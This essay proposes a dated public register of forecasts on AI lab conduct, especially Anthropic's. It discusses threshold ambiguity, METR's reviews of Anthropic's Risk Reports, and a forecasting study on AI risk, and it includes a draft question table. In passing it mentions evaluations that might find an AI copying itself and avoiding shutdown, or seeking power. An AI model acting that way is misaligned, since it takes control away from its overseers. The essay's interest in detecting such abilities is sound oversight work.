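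The same confusion returned in November 2026 over a more serious threshold, AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about the company and the other about a single model.

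The forecasting company FutureSearch has a live question, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, that accepts either a formal statement that a model has crossed a threshold or the activation of equivalent safeguards. This removes the ambiguity of May 2025. But FutureSearch decided that the share filing did not count, because Anthropic had not named a model. It gives a 78 percent chance of a qualifying event before 21 May 2027. It also warns that Anthropic might describe new safeguards as "policy updates", and the answer could then be "no" even though Anthropic had done everything the question was about.

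A number in the criteria does not remove the need for judgment. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, the non-profit evaluator METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. When a measurement falls that close to the threshold, the criteria need to specify whose conclusion counts and on what date.

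### Other ways a question can fail

In September 2023, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because of dangerous capabilities (*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*). The answer was "No" for all three, but it would have been the same if a lab had held back a model for two months without telling anyone.

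Embedded evaluators can help, within limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a deeper investigation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. An evaluator can therefore probably answer a short question, such as whether anyone used the new model for capabilities research within 14 days, even if it can't publish its evidence. The lab should agree in advance not to redact the answer.

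Labs can redefine the terms that a prediction relies on. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 without fully keeping that promise, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, in which the levels referred to sets of safeguards rather than kinds of model. Some Manifold creators had sensibly tied their questions to version 1.0 of the standard, but by then Anthropic had stopped classifying models that way. A question therefore needs the original definition, a plain description of the conduct at issue, and a judge with authority to match new terms to old ones.

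Prediction markets on lab conduct can be thin. The two smallest ASL-3 markets had 12 and 13 traders. In Mowshowitz's market for 2025, people traded about 18,000 units of play money, worth roughly $180, and the trader who asked for a payout accounted for 2,750 of those units. The Information reported that bets on a single OpenAI model release once reached nearly $10 million. People evidently care more about when products arrive than about whether a company keeps its word. A register doesn't need a market price if it collects forecasts from, say, ten named people on each side and publishes all of them.

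Lab employees should be free to publish forecasts in a separate column, but they shouldn't bet. An employee who bets anonymously on a training delay gains from knowledge that the other traders lack, and the price then reflects what has leaked. Someone in Mowshowitz's market for 2024 quoted Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, who had put the chance of reaching ASL-3 within six to nine months at "maybe 50% odds". That forecast was useful because Clinton made it in public under his own name. The scorer should use everyone's probabilities from the day of registration and ignore later changes.

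Publishing a forecast can change the conduct it predicts. If a prominent critic predicts that Anthropic will break the 14-day wait, its managers have an extra reason to keep it. This benefits the public but makes the critic look less accurate. To avoid influencing the lab, participants can keep some forecasts secret and publish only a cryptographic hash of each, a short code computed from the text. They release the text after the deadline, and anybody can check that it produces the same code. The organiser can also choose triggers outside the lab's control, such as a competitor's release, so that the lab can't choose a convenient time to be tested.

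### What adversarial collaboration has achieved

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most relevant example, on AI risk, in April and May 2023.

The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records on general questions. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

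They looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. In the institute's example of a good crux, a worried participant puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's risk estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent.

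One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would change their views. Worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opposing participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by around 5 percent.

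The two groups' best questions mostly differed. The worried group wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in AI systems caught seeking power. The groups hardly disagreed on familiar topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy.

Their views barely changed. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics had little to do with that drop. Of six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said the reason was the public and political attention that followed GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The institute found that the groups began from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the worried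 group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version of the study, has a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". But the participants were arguing about the rest of the century. A dispute over what two companies will do by next December should be easier to resolve, because most of the evidence will be available within the year.

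Forecasters have tried some questions of that kind. Besides the question about pauses, Metaculus users predicted whether each of the three labs would create a risk committee on its board before 2025. Only OpenAI did. They also predicted which labs would have a "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to human-level AI and help it instead. Again, only OpenAI had one. Only 21 people answered the first question and 17 the second, and nobody had to say how the answer would affect their opinion of the labs. FutureSearch's forecast is more recent and includes its reasoning, but it comes from one forecaster rather than two opposing sides.

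### A draft register for 2027

The ten questions below cover every disputed kind of conduct except competing to lead the frontier, which both sides now expect Anthropic to do. If a lab controls the only source that could answer a question and discloses nothing, the answer counts as "no".

| Question | What counts as a yes | Source | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model of 2027 for capabilities research | Signed statement by an embedded evaluator | 31 December |
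| Release hold | If a rival takes first place on the Artificial Analysis index by 31 May while Anthropic is withholding new models from general release, Anthropic continues to do so for 30 more days | The index and Anthropic's release notes | 30 June |
| Reviewed report | Anthropic publishes its next Risk Report by 28 February, and an outsider with the private version publishes a review of all of it | Anthropic's policy page and the reviewer's site | 31 May |
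| Redactions | That reviewer says the public version contains enough to judge Anthropic's conclusions | The review | 31 May |
| Rivals as a reason | Anthropic justifies going ahead in a Risk Report partly by comparing its risks with competitors' | Risk Reports | 31 December |
| Looser policy | Anthropic allows more than six months between Risk Reports, or requires outside review in fewer cases | The policy's change log | 31 December |
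| Revised draft | Anthropic publishes a draft federal bill that lets states set stricter rules on catastrophic risk | The draft | 30 April |
| Federal bill | The lab publicly supports a reintroduced FRONTIER Act without asking for weaker enforcement (one answer per lab) | Letters and public statements | 31 December |
| OpenAI delay | OpenAI begins a delay of at least 30 days in training or releasing its best model, mainly for safety and with no incident beforehand | OpenAI's statements, confirmed by an assessor | 31 December |
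| Safety's share | Anthropic reports that safety used at least 6 percent of its research computing power over the first half of the year, measured as in July 2026 | Anthropic's figures, confirmed by an evaluator | 31 July |

Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, so the report after the August 2026 one is due by about mid-February. The policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. After November's two statements, Anthropic could argue that the company has crossed the threshold but no model has. The register therefore covers whether a review appears, regardless of whether the policy requires one. Under the policy, reviewers should comment within 30 days,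 but METR's reviews of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November, so the register allows more than 30 days.

"Rivals as a reason" tests the critics' expectation that Anthropic will cite competitors when it wants to proceed. The company's policy requires written evidence that can be used for this test. Anthropic has to add an analysis of the competition to its report if it considers the industry's risk high and justifies its own decision partly by comparison with competitors. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

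The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so the question about it is void unless a member reintroduces the Act. The question about OpenAI follows from the company's statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The probabilities in the next table are made up to show the kind of difference an organiser should look for.

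| Question | Supporter | Critic | A yes, to the supporter | A yes, to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 85% | 50% | Anthropic keeps promises that no law enforces | It keeps cheap ones |
| Release hold | 60% | 20% | It gives up sales while behind | A real cost, and a reason to concede |
| Reviewed report | 85% | 55% | The new policy works as described | Reporting continues, though nothing has to stop |
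| Redactions | 50% | 20% | Outsiders can check the company's reasoning | Secrecy is a smaller problem than feared |
| Rivals as a reason | 30% | 65% | A candid account of a hard choice, but also a warning | The excuse arrived as predicted |
| Looser policy | 20% | 55% | The replacement is no firmer than the original | Anthropic has rewritten its rules again |
| Revised draft | 60% | 25% | The leaked draft was a mistake | Public pressure works on Anthropic |
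| Federal bill, Anthropic | 60% | 30% | It backs rules that bind it | Progress, unless the bill still overrides state law |
| Federal bill, OpenAI | 35% | 15% | OpenAI has changed course | A surprise that calls for a new view of OpenAI |
| OpenAI delay | 35% | 10% | Restraint is spreading between labs | OpenAI can stop without a scare |
| Safety's share | 60% | 30% | Safety is keeping up with growth | The share is steady but small |

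Some of the critic's entries play down a good result. That is allowed if the critic writes them before the result, because the probabilities still determine how far the critic must change their view. A critic who gave the 14-day wait only a 50 percent chance can't claim in December to have expected it all along, though they can still say it was easy for the lab.

The organiser should also say beforehand which answers are related. "Reviewed report" and "Redactions" depend on the same document and perhaps on the same reviewer, so good results on both should count for little more than a good result on one. The Forecasting Research Institute did not resolve this problem in its study because it had not asked participants how their cruxes were related.

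### Whether registration would settle the dispute

The obvious reason for doubt is that the institute's participants spent eight weeks on the task and ended almost as far apart as they began. The researchers also point out that when people disagree strongly, no single question is likely to bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less. A critic who thinks any company building superintelligence is reckless would not change that opinion because Anthropic published a report in February. The register also does not show what would have happened if nobody had founded the labs.

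Registering predictions also raises practical problems. Good questions take time to write, and the people with the strongest views may refuse to take part, perhaps because they fear a bad score. Labs can decline to let evaluators answer. Participants may argue over definitions even after careful work on them. The emphasis on extinction in the institute's summary confused one reader, who thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

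Most of this is true, but it sets a higher standard than a register needs to meet. People would use the register to find out who predicts the labs' conduct better, and they can find that out even if nobody's opinion about building AI changes. It would also have prevented some long arguments. If what Yudkowsky said about the scaling policy at a conference, or what Amodei told investors about the frontier, had gone into a dated public record with a probability attached, nobody would have needed to reconstruct it. A lab's refusal to let an evaluator answer a yes-or-no question also gives outsiders some information.

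The institute found that, for both of its groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The researchers think this is most likely because people expect a trusted colleague to change their mind only for good evidence. If the same is true here, one respected critic conceding on the release hold, or one Anthropic employee conceding on the looser policy, could influence more people than all eleven results.

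Many people who need the answers have not chosen a side. Someone deciding in January 2028 whether to take a job at Anthropic, or a legislator deciding whether to accept a voluntary promise instead of a law, could look up what each side predicted a year earlier and how often it was right.
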